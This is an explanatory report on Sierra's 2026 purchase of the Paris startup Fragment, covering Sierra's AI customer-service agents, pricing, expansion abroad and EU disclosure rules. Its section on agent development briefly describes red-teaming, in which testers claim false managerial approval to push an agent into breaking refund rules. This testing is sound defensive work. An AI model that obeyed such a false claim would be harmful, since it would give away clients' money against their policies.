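# Sierra's acquisition of the French startup Fragment

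## Sierra and the business of AI customer service agents

Sierra is a San Francisco company that builds AI agents for customer service. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks, such as changing an order. On 23 April 2026, Sierra announced that it had bought Fragment, a small Paris startup, and that Fragment's two founders would join Sierra to develop agents in France. The companies disclosed little about the deal, so most of the clues to its purpose come from what Sierra sells, how it charges and what it needs to grow.

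Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor founded Sierra in 2023. They had met at Google in 2005, where Taylor helped create Google Maps. Taylor later became chief technology officer of Facebook and then co-chief executive of the business software company Salesforce. Bavor stayed at Google for 18 years and ran products such as Gmail and Google Drive. Fortune's *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million* (Robison, 2024) traces the company to a long lunch in Palo Alto just after Taylor left Salesforce. The two agreed to start a company before they knew what it would make, according to Contrary Research (2026).

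Taylor has also chaired the board of OpenAI since November 2023. OpenAI supplies some of the models inside Sierra's agents. Asked about a conflict of interest, Taylor told Robison that Sierra does not compete directly with OpenAI and that he could recuse himself from decisions where the two overlap.

Sierra chose early on to build agents for its clients, whereas most software companies would sell the tools and let clients build their own. "Most people just want to buy a couch," Bavor told Robison, as opposed to the lumber and the cushions. Sierra has since released tools that let a client's own staff do much of the work, but on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, it still promises every customer a dedicated team to build the agent and keep improving it. New customers therefore require more work from skilled people.

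### From a request to a completed action

*Bye bye, bots! 5 reasons to say “Hello!” to AI agents*, a 2024 sales piece from Sierra, describes a shopper who wants to exchange a pair of headphones but cannot find the order number. A scripted chatbot follows a fixed tree of questions. If its designers made the order number a required step and the shopper's reply fits no branch, the bot asks for the number again. Taylor called such bots "multiple choice machines" on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe.

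An AI agent uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, instead of the chatbot's decision tree. Sierra's *The Guide to AI Agents* describes the steps for a general audience, and they fit the headphone case well. One call to a model condenses the conversation into a short summary (exchange, headphones, no order number). A second call proposes possible next moves, and a third rates them. Here the best move is to ask for the shopper's email address instead of the order number. The model has no record of what the shopper bought, so the agent looks up the purchase in the retailer's order system through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

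The agent then checks the request against fixed rules that the language model cannot override. If the retailer allows exchanges for 30 days, for example, the people who build the agent write that limit as a rule, and the agent cannot book an exchange on day 31, whatever the shopper says. Within the 30 days, the agent enters the exchange in the order system, and a final model call generates the reply. Separate "supervisor" models check answers for factual errors and watch for misuse. If a request falls outside the agent's scope, the agent passes the case to an employee with a summary so that the shopper does not have to start again. Robison reported that in 2024 a typical Sierra agent used four or five models on each incoming message.

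The completed exchange is what separates an agent from a chatbot. The accounting firm Deloitte draws the line in much the same place in *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product*: a chatbot built on generative AI mostly answers questions within one interaction, while an agent can open a case, start the refund and update the account. Some of these actions reach beyond the office. The agent of the radio company SiriusXM can send a refresh signal to a subscriber's satellite radio, to take an example from Sierra's *What is an AI agent?*

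Sierra's sales piece overstates the contrast between scripted bots and agents built on language models. A scripted bot can also query an order system, and it could offer the email address as an alternative if somebody had written that branch. A language model can handle requests that nobody scripted. But it can also state a policy that does not exist, a fault that scripts lack, which is why the fixed rules and supervisors are there.

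An agent's resolution rate is the share of contacts it settles without a human employee. Taylor gave a range of 70 to 90% on Cheeky Pint in March 2026, with the finance software company Ramp at the top. These figures come from the seller and probably lean towards clients with good results.

### Paying for results

Business software companies have mostly charged by the seat, a yearly fee for each user whether or not that person logs in. Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays for each result that meets criteria the two sides agreed beforehand. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, from December 2024, gives the examples of a resolved support conversation, a cancellation averted by the agent and an extra sale. In *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models ft. Bret Taylor of Sierra*, a talk for Sequoia Capital, one of Sierra's investors, Taylor said that under the typical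 contract the client pays a pre-negotiated rate when the agent resolves the issue alone, and nothing when the agent has to bring in a person.

Sierra argues for charging by outcome partly by criticising its older rivals. A company that sells seats to call centres loses seats as its own AI improves, so it has a reason to hold that AI back. Sierra concedes that an agent that only greets and routes callers may be better priced per conversation. In *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), it added that charging by outcome is more complex than charging by seat or by usage, and works only where the software acts on its own and the result can be clearly traced to it.

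Sierra publishes no price list. In *AI support agents vs help desk SaaS*, the research firm Sacra estimates that a resolution costs about $1.50 with AI and about $15 with a human. Fin, a competing agent, has a published rate of $0.99 per resolution, according to Fin's *Sierra AI Pricing*. Taylor put the cost of a phone call with a human employee at $10 to $20, and less for simple cases.

In an example with invented numbers, a retailer receives 100,000 contacts a year, and each costs $10 when an employee handles it. The agent resolves 70% of them at a fixed price of $2 per resolution, and employees handle the rest.

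| Invented case | Paid to Sierra | Cost of staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees handle everything | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent resolves 70% | $140,000 | $300,000 | $440,000 |
| Agent resolves 50% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Agent resolves 70%, remaining cases cost $14 each | $140,000 | $420,000 | $560,000 |
| Agent resolves 70%, contacts double | $280,000 | $600,000 | $880,000 |

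The headline saving is $560,000, more than half the old bill. That figure depends on the retailer spending less on staff as their work shrinks, and it excludes the cost of setting up the agent.

The last two rows are based on Taylor's comments on Cheeky Pint. He said that once an agent takes the easy cases, the ones that reach employees are harder and take longer. He also described a retailer whose customer conversations rose two- or threefold when a new agent replaced its old system. Costs hardly fell, but Taylor said the chief executive was delighted to be hearing from customers. In the invented example, the saving disappears at about 227,000 contacts, a little over twice the starting volume, which is consistent with the retailer's experience.

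### Who bears the loss when the agent fails

Suppose the resolution rate drops from 70% to 50%. For each additional contact the agent fails to settle, Sierra loses its $2 fee and still has to pay for the computing, while the retailer saves $2 but spends $10 on an employee. Sierra's income falls by $40,000 and the retailer's total bill rises by $160,000. Both lose money, which is consistent with Sierra's description of its incentives as aligned with its clients', but the retailer bears four-fifths of the combined loss in this example.

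A failure that looks like a success is worse. If an agent grants a refund that the policy forbids, the shopper leaves happy and the contact may well count as resolved, in which case the retailer pays for both the refund and the resolution.

Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026), its standard contract as of 20 August 2026, leaves most of that risk with the client. The client accepts that the agent's output may be inaccurate and is responsible for judging its accuracy before relying on it. Neither side is liable for the other's lost profits or goodwill. With a few exceptions, such as infringement of intellectual property, total liability is capped at the fees the client paid over the previous twelve months, or twice that for a breach of the data-processing terms that leads to a security incident. In the invented example, the ordinary cap is $140,000. If an agent wrongly gave away $500,000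 in refunds, the retailer would lose at least $360,000, and it would recover the rest only if Sierra was liable. Clients as large as Sierra's may negotiate better terms, but their contracts are private.

Prepayment can shift more of the risk to the buyer. The AWS Marketplace listing offers a set quantity of use over the length of the contract, with fees that can't be canceled or refunded. Deloitte describes one form of outcome-based pricing in which the client buys a number of successful outcomes in advance and may lose any it doesn't use. If a Sierra contract worked that way, a retailer that prepaid for 70,000 resolutions and got 50,000 would still pay the full $140,000. It is not public whether any Sierra contracts have such terms. Fin sells a rival product, but it advises buyers to ask useful questions about minimum commitments, who pays when an employee finishes what the agent began,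 and whether Sierra grades its own performance.

### Sierra's size before the deal

Startups like Sierra usually report their size as annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription and contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate, not profit or revenue already earned. Sierra's ARR was about $20 million in late 2024 and reached $100 million in November 2025, seven quarters after the launch (Sierra, 2025). It had passed $150 million by February 2026, according to Sierra's *Year two in review*, and a month later Taylor put it at around $165 million on Cheeky Pint.

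Companies calculate annual recurring revenue (ARR) in different ways. Many AI startups multiply one good month by twelve, so the figure can fall quickly when users leave. Taylor told the technology newsletter Sources, for *Sierra's revenue flex*, that Sierra counts contracts of at least twelve months and bills them yearly in advance. This makes its ARR more reliable, but billing in advance seems slightly at odds with the promise that clients pay only for results, because it is hard to bill today for revenue that depends wholly on how many customer issues its agents resolve next year. The most likely explanation is that clients commit to a certain volume up front.

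In September 2025, Sierra announced that it had raised $350 million at a $10 billion valuation, which means investors paid that sum for roughly 3.5% of the company. The investment firm Greenoaks led the round. It had also led the previous one, which raised $175 million at a $4.5 billion valuation in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra raises $350M in funding at $10B valuation* (2025). Including the $110 million from its launch, Sierra had raised $635 million over three rounds.

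Sierra's $10 billion valuation is about 65 times its annual recurring revenue (ARR) in February 2026. According to Contrary Research, Five9 and NICE, two listed companies that sell call-centre software, traded at roughly 1.8 to 2.5 times revenue in 2025. The ratios are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to mean that investors were paying for growth that had yet to happen. They were betting that Sierra could win some of the money spent on customer service wages. Contrary Research reports that the United States has 2.7 million customer service representatives earning $42,000 on average, which comes to about $113 billion a year.

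### Why a company buys a startup

Sierra had to hire to grow at that rate. It had roughly 300 employees in November 2025, and Taylor told Sources that "doubling or more" within a year was possible, mostly for customer-facing jobs and for expansion abroad, where it was already opening offices. Half its customers had revenue above $1 billion, and companies of that size expect a lot of attention. Taylor also expected the industry to consolidate, saying "you either earn the right to consolidate or you get consolidated," but he said Sierra was not yet looking for acquisitions.

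A company may buy a startup for its staff, its technology, or its customers and local contacts. A purchase made mainly for the staff is called an acqui-hire. The buyer gets a team that already works well together, often including founders who would not have applied for a job, and may well shut down the team's product. Sierra bought Receptive AI, a maker of voice software, in March 2025, and the stated reason was the startup's technology. A year later it bought Opera Tech in Tokyo, seemingly for both staff and local contacts, since Opera Tech's founders joined to lead Sierra in Japan.

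Buyers seldom say how much each motive counted, and they usually praise both the team and the technology when they announce a deal. What happens to the product and the founders afterwards is better evidence. A product that stays on sale or is built into the buyer's own suggests that the buyer wanted the technology or the customers. If the product disappears and the founders take named posts at the buyer, the deal was probably an acqui-hire.

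## Sierra's first acquisitions and its move abroad, 2025 to March 2026

By that test, Sierra made its first purchase mostly for technology. It announced on 26 March 2025 that it had bought Receptive AI. Customer Service Manager's *Sierra Strengthens AI Agent Roadmap with Fragment Acquisition* dates the deal a year later. Sierra praised Receptive's founders, Ajeet Grewal and Venu Satuluri, for their work on voice agents, and wrote that their technology was already running in Sierra's product.

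Sierra introduced phone agents on 9 October 2024 and less than six months later called voice its biggest channel, without specifying whether it was counting conversations, minutes or fees. The claim is plausible, since calls handled by employees are expensive and clients save a lot by automating them. Sierra's examples were setting up Sonos speakers, refreshing a SiriusXM radio and finding out why an ADT alarm is beeping. In all three, the caller is probably standing next to the device and would rather talk than type.

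### What Receptive added

Phone calls make an agent's job harder. The shopper with the headphones could type an email address into a chat window, but on the phone they have to spell it out, perhaps over traffic noise, and if the agent gets one letter wrong, it won't find the purchase. Callers also interrupt. A typical voice agent turns speech into text, works out a reply and turns it into speech, and each step adds a delay that the caller hears as silence. Sierra wrote in October 2025 that this delay shapes whether a voice agent feels human or robotic.

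Receptive had worked on several of these problems for very different customers. The startup advertised a round-the-clock phone receptionist for $39 a month in its App Store listing, *Receptive*. The software answered calls and text messages, let callers interrupt it, filtered out background noise, transferred calls to a person, and kept recordings and transcripts. A farm that takes in tourists gave it a very positive review.

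Sierra is very unlikely to have wanted those customers, because it was selling to very large companies and even a thousand subscribers at that price would have brought in less than $500,000 a year. But farms and insurance companies need much the same software to handle noise and interruptions.

Sierra said the purchase would let clients build an agent once and use it on any channel. If a retailer shortens its exchange period from 30 days to 14, for example, its staff can change one rule for both phone and chat instead of having to remember to update two separate agents. The technology was "already integrated" on the day of the announcement, so either the deal had closed some time before or the two companies had been working together. Sierra did not say which, and it gave no price.

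### London, Singapore and Tokyo

Six months after the Receptive deal, Sierra's only office outside the United States was in London. *Office Coordinator, London*, a job advert from 24 September 2025, lists it alongside San Francisco, Atlanta and New York. Two months after the London office opened, Bavor introduced its head, Suveer Kothari, a colleague of more than fifteen years from Google, in Sierra's *London calling*. The office served companies across the UK and Europe, so any French client would have dealt with London at first.

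Sierra expanded next to Singapore, its headquarters for Southeast Asia, on 3 November 2025. When Taylor and Bavor were starting the company, they asked businesses about their worst operational problems and heard about everything from hiring to forecasts. According to Sierra's *Singapore, here we come*, a late-evening conversation with Anthony Tan, chief executive of the Singaporean app company Grab, played a large part in their decision to focus on customer support.

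Sierra also has a large customer there, the telecoms company Singtel, whose assistant is called Shirley. MARKETECH APAC's *Singtel partners with Sierra to roll out agentic AI across customer engagement* reports that Shirley has handled over 70,000 cases and completed 73% of troubleshooting cases and 76% of sign-up requests without staff. Those figures come from the two companies and are in line with the resolution rates Taylor gives for Sierra as a whole, although the completed cases may include a few in which the customer gave up.

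On 4 December 2025 Sierra announced an office in Tokyo and an investment of undisclosed size from SoftBank Vision Fund 2, a technology fund run by the Japanese group SoftBank. In Sierra's *Aspiring to omotenashi*, Bavor called SoftBank the best partner he could think of for getting started in Japan, so Sierra evidently expected help from the fund as well as money. SoftBank knows most of the large Japanese companies that Sierra would like to sell to.

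The title refers to omotenashi, the Japanese ideal of hospitality in which a host anticipates what a guest needs. Bavor wrote that omotenashi is not about business outcomes, an ideal that fits awkwardly with Sierra's practice of charging by the outcome. But a few lines later he argued that well-treated customers spend more and stay longer.

### Paris

On 15 December 2025, eleven days after Tokyo, Sierra announced that it was coming to France. *Call my agent*, a short Sierra post in English and French, singles out aerospace, energy and luxury companies as those Sierra hopes to serve.

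The list seems intended more to praise French industry than to identify likely customers. Aerospace manufacturers sell mainly to airlines and governments, so they get few calls from consumers. Energy is a better fit because household suppliers get many calls about bills and moving house. Luxury houses have fewer customers and sell personal attention along with their goods, so saving on staff would matter less to them than whether the agent sounded right. Sierra's known customers elsewhere are mostly banks, insurers, retailers, telecoms companies and subscription services. The post mentions none of these, although France has many of them.

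It also does not mention a French customer. Sacra names seventeen of Sierra's clients. Fourteen are American, and the others are Singtel, the Spanish bank Santander and the Brazilian bank Nubank. The list is incomplete, and large companies often keep their suppliers private, so Sierra may have had French clients through London, but there is no public confirmation of one from this period.

Bavor seems to have written the Paris post too. Its author recalls working on Google Cardboard, a cheap virtual reality viewer that two French engineers invented in Paris, and Sierra credits Bavor in its job adverts with starting and leading Google's virtual reality work. The post gives no address, opening date or head of office. Sierra wrote that it could not think of a better place to "build our team next" and invited people to apply, which suggests that the Paris team was still largely a plan in December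 2025.

### Madrid and Sydney

Sierra announced two more locations in early 2026, Madrid on 12 March and Sydney on 23 March, and added Munich and Seoul in August. The week before the Madrid announcement, Taylor visited Barcelona and Madrid and met representatives of some of Spain's best-known companies at the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank. Sierra wrote in *All about the agent* that it was already working with several of the biggest businesses in Spain, but made no such claim about France.

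| Office | Announced | Local customers, according to Sierra's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| London | By September 2025 | "Huge interest" from British and European companies |
| Singapore | 3 November 2025 | A fast-growing customer base in Southeast Asia |
| Tokyo | 4 December 2025 | None mentioned |
| Paris | 15 December 2025 | None mentioned |
| Madrid | 12 March 2026 | Several of Spain's biggest businesses, unnamed |
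| Sydney | 23 March 2026 | None mentioned |

Sierra thus followed existing customers to Singapore and Madrid, but it seems to have gone to Tokyo, Paris and Sydney to look for customers, or at least had none there that it could talk about.

A local office provides people who can win over a large company and then work with its staff to build the agent. Sierra did not need the offices to handle other languages. Its agents work in over 30, according to *No worries vs please hold*, Sierra's Sydney announcement, and the agent of the British retailer Next covers 48 languages in 83 countries, presumably without needing a Sierra office in each.

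That work takes up a lot of skilled staff time. In the Madrid post, Sierra reported that Next went live in six weeks, the US health insurer Cigna in eight and Singtel in ten. Sierra chose these examples to advertise, so the typical launch may well be slower. At eight weeks each, one team could manage at most about six launches a year, and fewer if it kept working with clients after launch, as Sierra promises to do.

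Sierra had been training some of these people itself, through a programme it announced in November 2024. New graduates spend 18 months building agents with customers, working as both engineers and product managers. But a graduate who joins in Tokyo or Paris needs a year or more to learn the job, and starts without contacts such as the head of customer service at a big bank.

### Opera Tech

On 27 March 2026, four days after the Sydney announcement, Sierra said it had bought Opera Tech, a Tokyo startup that made AI agents for large companies. Keita Morikawa, the chief executive, and Kiyohito Kunii, the chief technology officer, had started it in late 2024. It was 17 months old, according to Shibuya Startup Support's *Growth Hub #16* (2026), an event notice from a Tokyo district's office for startups.

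Sierra's stated reasons concerned Japan, which it called one of the world's most demanding markets for business software, where companies expect precision and a long-term partnership from their suppliers. It wrote that Opera Tech's team had "deep local relationships" and firsthand experience with leading Japanese companies. Sierra had little of either to show, since the five successful customers it listed in the same announcement are from Singapore, Britain and the United States.

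Deep relationships are a lot to claim for a company less than a year and a half old. Some probably came from the founders' earlier careers and from their investors. ContentGrip's *OPERA TECH raises ¥90M to expand AI-powered contact center automation for enterprises* reports that the leadership had worked at the consulting firm McKinsey and its AI arm, QuantumBlack. The ¥90 million, about $600,000, came from individual investors led by Nobuhiro Ariyasu, including former executives of the online retailer Rakuten, the marketplace Mercari and the staffing company Persol. Neither Sierra nor ContentGrip names any of Opera Tech's customers, so the claim is hard to check.

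Opera Tech's products overlapped heavily with Sierra's. ContentGrip describes three products for finance, telecoms and infrastructure companies. One answered calls and carried out tasks, another monitored the quality of conversations, and the third helped find sales leads. Sierra already sold agents that did the first job and had its own tools for checking conversations. Sierra's announcement does not name Opera Tech's products or explain what would happen to them, whereas its announcement about Receptive a year earlier focused mainly on the technology.

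The startup had experience with the work Sierra needed. It sold AI development and consulting as well as software, according to *OPERA*, a profile by the investment data company Preqin. Its staff were therefore used to building systems for particular clients, which is most of what agent development involves. By June 2026 Morikawa was leading agent development at Sierra Japan. Shibuya Startup Support wrote that Sierra had wanted teams that knew how to deploy agents in companies in their own markets. That summary was written to promote an event, but Morikawa was the guest speaker, and it fits the job he was given.

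Two days before the purchase, Sierra had launched Ghostwriter, an agent that builds and improves other agents from a plain description of what the client wants. If Ghostwriter works as advertised, each new client should require fewer hours of engineering. Sierra would still need people who can get a meeting with a Japanese bank and assure it that somebody in Tokyo will answer the phone when the agent goes wrong. Better tools may even have made local contacts relatively more valuable to Sierra, because selling becomes the slow part once engineering is faster.

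Sierra did not publish a price for Opera Tech, but the deal was probably small. Sierra's photograph of the two teams together shows ten people. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Sierra, lists seventeen lawyers who worked on the deal, including specialists in employee benefits, privacy and tax.

In Japan, Sierra announced an office first and bought a local startup, Opera Tech, 113 days later. The office may have been very new by then. Sierra wrote in *Announcing our partnership with SoftBank Corp*, from July 2026, that it had opened its first Tokyo office "earlier this year", so the office opened at least four weeks after the December announcement. Opera Tech's staff may well have been among the first people to work there.

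## Fragment and its sale to Sierra, April 2026

Less than four weeks after announcing the Opera Tech deal, Sierra bought a second local startup, this time in Paris. Fragment was founded in 2023, the same year as Sierra, but had stayed very small. Little public information about it is available. Most of it comes from the profile its founders gave Y Combinator, a US programme that gives young startups money and advice in return for shares. Other websites have copied that profile with small additions.

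### What Fragment's software did

Fragment's founders expected every company using AI to need people involved, and software for passing work between the AI and those people. They started with operations teams at fintech companies, which sell financial services through software, according to Altss' *Fragment*, a copy of the profile. These teams do work that users of a payments app rarely see, such as checking the passport of someone opening an account. Companies are wary of leaving such decisions to software alone because a wrong approval can lead to a fine and a wrong refusal loses a customer.

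Fragment planned to first organise the tasks people were already doing by hand, and then make it easier to automate them under human supervision.

*Fragment*, a software directory entry from August 2025 or earlier, describes the first stage in some detail, though it is second-hand and reads like marketing. An operations team's tasks are often scattered over several programs, with complaints in Zendesk or Intercom and payment problems in Stripe. Fragment gathered them into one list and assigned them to staff automatically. It also tracked the cost of each task, forecast staffing needs and helped teams meet their response-time targets. Companies that outsourced some of the work could use the cost figures to negotiate with their contractors.

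Suppose an applicant sends a bank a blurred photo of a passport. The bank's software cannot read the date of birth, so a person has to check the photo. Fragment would add the task to the list and give it to an available employee, who reads the date or asks for a better photo. The bank would then know what the check cost and whether the applicant got an answer in time.

The profile has much less detail on the second stage. In the passport example, a model would presumably propose a date of birth and an employee would confirm or correct it. If employees correct the model on 2 out of 1,000 clear photos but 150 out of 1,000 blurred ones, the bank can let the model handle the clear ones alone and have employees keep checking the rest. It is unclear how much of this system Fragment had built by 2026. The directory calls the product a foundation for "future automation", which suggests it was still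 mainly a tool for managing people.

Sierra's agents also hand some cases to people. Fragment's software handled the next step, when a case waits in a queue for an employee to pick it up.

### A price per seat

Fragment charged per seat, a pricing model that Sierra criticises its older rivals for using. The directory lists a starter plan at $500 a month for ten operators and a larger one from $1,000 a month for 25, which is $40 to $50 per operator. Bigger customers had to ask for a price.

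This gave Fragment an incentive to automate less of its customers' work. For example, a company that does 60,000 identity checks a month at ten minutes each needs 10,000 hours of work, or 84 employees if each spends 120 hours a month on checks. If Fragment helped automate 80% of the checks, the remaining 2,000 hours would require only 17 employees. At $40 a seat, Fragment's monthly fee would fall by about 70%, from $3,360 to $1,000, the minimum for the larger plan. Fragment could have changed its prices as automation grew, but there is no public sign that it did.

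### Money and staff

Fragment took part in Y Combinator's Summer 2023 batch. Zero G Talent, a jobs site that republishes Y Combinator's data, lists only one investment in Fragment, $500,000 from a single investor in September 2023. That amount was Y Combinator's standard investment at the time, so the investor was almost certainly Y Combinator.

The $500,000, spread over the 31 months until the sale, comes to about $16,000 a month to cover two founders' pay, computing and all other expenses. The founders could have managed on that by paying themselves little, but Fragment probably also had some sales or raised money that it did not announce. Neither Altss nor the directory names a customer.

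Zero G Talent lists "2+" employees for Fragment, which may mean only the founders. It also places Fragment in San Francisco, although it lists both founders in France and Sierra calls the company Paris-based. The San Francisco address is probably due to Y Combinator, which runs its programme there.

### Olivier Moindrot and Guillaume Genthial

The founders had already dealt with the problem Fragment was meant to solve. Olivier Moindrot, the chief executive, had created and led the AI team at MetaMap, a startup that verifies people's identities for other businesses. There, he and Guillaume Genthial built internal tools that processed a million identity checks a month using automation and 300 human agents, according to Zero G Talent's *Olivier Moindrot*.

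If people had handled every check, each of the 300 would have had to complete about 3,300 a month, or one every three minutes of a 160-hour month without a break. So the software must have settled many of the checks, or at least made them very quick. MetaMap still needed 300 people, which may explain why its engineers would conclude that AI needs good software for the people who work with it.

Genthial was Fragment's chief technology officer. Zero G Talent's *Guillaume Genthial* also lists him as leading the AI team of an identity-check provider, presumably MetaMap, so the two may have led the team together or one after the other. He had earlier worked on language models for healthcare, on large-scale ad recommendations at Criteo, a French advertising company, and on software that reads text from images, which is a big part of checking a passport.

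Moindrot studied at Stanford and at École Polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris, where he came first in the entrance exam. Polytechnique's graduates run many of France's largest companies, so the degree may help Sierra get meetings there, though Sierra is not known to have said so. That would be a weaker advantage than the "deep local relationships" Sierra saw in Opera Tech's team. The founders' biographies include a lot of engineering but don't mention any French clients.

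### The announcement of 23 April 2026

In *Sierra acquires Fragment in France*, Taylor and Bavor (2026) described Fragment as a company that "helps businesses scale their operations using AI", freeing employees for more valuable work. The post carries both names, but Bavor evidently wrote it, since a passage quoted by Customer Service Manager includes "Bret and I".

Bavor's description puts more weight on AI than the founders' own profile, which described "task management" for manual work first and more automation later. Fragment may have changed a lot by 2026, or Bavor may have picked the part that best suited Sierra.

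Bavor introduced the deal by calling European businesses "some of the earliest adopters of applied AI". The quoted passages contain no figures to support this claim. Sierra had opened offices in Europe and was trying to sell there, so it had good reason to flatter potential customers, as its Paris announcement had flattered French industry. The remark shows that Sierra wanted people to see the purchase as part of its European expansion.

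Bavor wrote that the founders would bring "valuable strength to our agent development efforts in France". Agent development is the work of building, testing and improving an AI agent for one company. The word "efforts" implies that Sierra had already begun this work in France, but Bavor did not say how many people were doing it or for which clients. Sacra also gives the purpose of the deal as adding agent-development capacity in France. Customer Service Manager writes more generally that the founders will help with engineering.

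Bavor also called Moindrot and Genthial passionate about "better, more human customer experiences with AI", which is more Sierra's own slogan than a description of the two men. Sierra had promised "better, more human customer experiences" when it bought Receptive, and used close variants when it announced its offices in Madrid and Sydney. In their Y Combinator biographies, the founders wrote about speeding up AI adoption and helping operations teams at fintech and insurance technology companies, but neither mentioned customer service.

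Customer support and operations overlap, however. Fragment connected to Zendesk and Intercom, which are mainly customer support tools, and the directory lists faster replies to customers among the product's uses. A customer who phones to ask why an account is still locked is often waiting for someone in operations to check a document.

### What remains undisclosed

The price is not public. Fragment's small size suggests the price was low compared with the $635 million Sierra had raised. But engineers who can build AI agents are expensive to hire, so a buyer may pay far more for a two-person company than its sales would justify.

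Sierra named only the two founders as joining. If Fragment had other employees, it is not known whether Sierra hired them. The founders' job titles are also unknown, so it is unclear whether either was to run the Paris office or manage other engineers.

The biggest gap is what happened to Fragment's product. Y Combinator's data marks Fragment as "Acquired", which only records the sale. The quoted passages don't mention whether Sierra kept selling the software, built it into its own platform or shut it down. Sierra said Receptive's technology was already part of its own product, but it is not known to have said the same of Fragment's.

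The answer matters most to Fragment's customers, if it still had any. A fintech company that uses one list for all its compliance checks cannot easily do without it, because the company may break the law if it misses checks. The company would need to know how long the software would keep running and who would hold its records, which could include details from identity documents. Fragment may have told its customers this privately.

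### The third purchase in thirteen months

Customer Service Manager describes Fragment as Sierra's third acquisition "in recent months", after "late-March purchases" of Opera Tech and Receptive AI. Fragment is the third, but the Receptive AI deal dates from March 2025. Sierra's blog index lists the Opera Tech and Receptive AI announcements a year and a day apart, so a reader who overlooks the year would place them in the same week.

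The wording of the Receptive announcement confirms the earlier date. Sierra wrote in it that voice had "only been available since October" and that its platform was just over a year old. Sierra launched its phone agents in October 2024 and its platform in February 2024, so both remarks fit March 2025, not March 2026. Sierra's list of posts between 23 March and 20 April 2026 also includes Opera Tech but not the Receptive post.

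Fragment was Sierra's third announced purchase in thirteen months and its second of 2026. Sacra mistakenly counts only two, Opera Tech and Fragment.

Sierra bought a maker of voice software, announced no other deal for a year, and then bought two startups in 27 days, each in a country where it had recently announced an office. This looks somewhat more selective than three purchases within a month would have.

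### Other companies called Fragment

A different company called Fragment, with no known connection to Sierra's purchase, came to public attention six months after the sale. Metinko (2026) reported in *Procurement startup Fragment launches with $56M*, published by Axios on 28 October, that it is based in San Francisco, sells AI agents that help manufacturers with purchasing and payments, and has raised $56 million. Its chief executive is Pranav Mulgund, and it was founded in 2025, two years after the Paris startup.

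The Paris startup is easy to confuse with a newer company, Fragment Data Technologies. The newer company was raising its own money and discussing another round in October, which would be unlikely if Sierra had bought it in April. But the two have similar pitches. General Catalyst's *Fragment Data Technologies*, an investor's page about the newer company, describes AI agents that take over repetitive work from operations teams and outsourcing firms. The newer company also has an indirect link to Sierra, because one of its investors, Roelof Botha, used to head Sequoia, which has invested in Sierra.

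A third company, FRAGMENT, makes ledger software that tracks money for fintech companies. Its backers include Stripe and BoxGroup. At least one database has confused it with the Paris startup. Extruct's *Fragment Analysis* describes the Paris startup's product but credits it with a $9 million seed round in July 2024 and names two people other than Moindrot and Genthial as its founders. BoxGroup is listed among the investors, so the round probably belongs to the ledger company.

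The error could mislead anyone trying to guess what Sierra paid. Startup investors usually have the right to be repaid before the founders receive anything, so a $9 million round would suggest a price of at least that much if the founders gained from the sale. With $500,000 raised, they could have done well from a much smaller deal.

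## What developing agents in France involves

Bavor wrote that Fragment's founders would strengthen agent development in France, so what that work involves helps explain why Sierra wanted them. On 18 June 2026, two months after the purchase, Sierra advertised in Paris for more people to do it. The job, *Software Engineer, Agent*, involves taking responsibility for an agent from the first pilot until well after launch. Sierra wanted people who are comfortable working directly with customers and listed founder experience as a bonus, a description that fits Moindrot and Genthial well.

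The strategist in Sierra's *Strategist, Agent Development (French speaking)*, posted a day later, works with the engineers and product managers, runs several projects at once and explains technical matters to the client's staff. Only this second advert asks for French. Sierra apparently expects its Paris engineers to work in English and leave much of the communication with clients to strategists. An engineer who speaks French can read a client's documents and question its employees without an intermediary.

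### From documents to launch

The developer first collects whatever the company has on how it treats its customers. Sierra's job posting *Agent Strategist* lists written procedures, call transcripts, recordings and process documents. These rarely agree. For example, a French electricity supplier might have a ten-page procedure for customers who are moving house, and an experienced employee might know that nobody has followed page six for years. The developer has to find that employee and ask, probably in French.

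The developer then connects the agent to the systems where the supplier keeps its contracts and bills. Sierra has a library of ready-made connections for common software, but large, old companies often run systems that no library covers. Sierra mentions a travel company with more than 20 people to consult and no APIs, but doesn't explain how its strategist got around that.

The supplier then sets limits on what the agent can do. It might let the agent end a contract on a future date but not write off a debt, and a developer turns that decision into a fixed rule. The supplier has to make the decision itself because it bears most of the loss if the agent gives money away. Besides its supervisor models, Sierra sells monitors that evaluate conversations continuously.

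Before launch, the team tests the agent on simulated customers, each played by a language model that has been given a goal and a temperament. Strategists may run hundreds of these conversations in a day. They also do "red teaming", in which someone tries to make the agent break its rules, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved a refund.

Sierra likes to launch early and learn from real customers. In its most extreme example, a services company had planned a rollout over several months but launched a first agent in under 48 hours because of a major storm. That agent presumably handled far fewer kinds of request than the planned one.

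After launch, the team looks for conversations that went wrong and fixes the cause. In Sierra's *Agent Studio*, each person tests changes in a private copy, and the team reviews them before releasing a new version. The software also flags subjects customers ask about that the company's documents don't cover. Sierra credits constant correction with raising one delivery platform's resolution rate by about 30%. It doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, so a rate of 50% could have become 65% or 80%.

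### Telling callers that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has also required providers of agents in France to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. The duty applies regardless of the system's level of risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

The law firm chose that title because the EU had just postponed other parts of the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The law left the duty to inform people in place, and Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* adds that chatbots get no grace period. A separate duty to mark synthetic audio as AI-generated has a grace period, but only for systems already on the market. It ends on 2 December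 2026, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

Sierra's clients may have to comply as well as Sierra. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) counts companies that have developed a chatbot under their own brand as providers. Many clients give their agents a name of their own, as Singtel does with Shirley.

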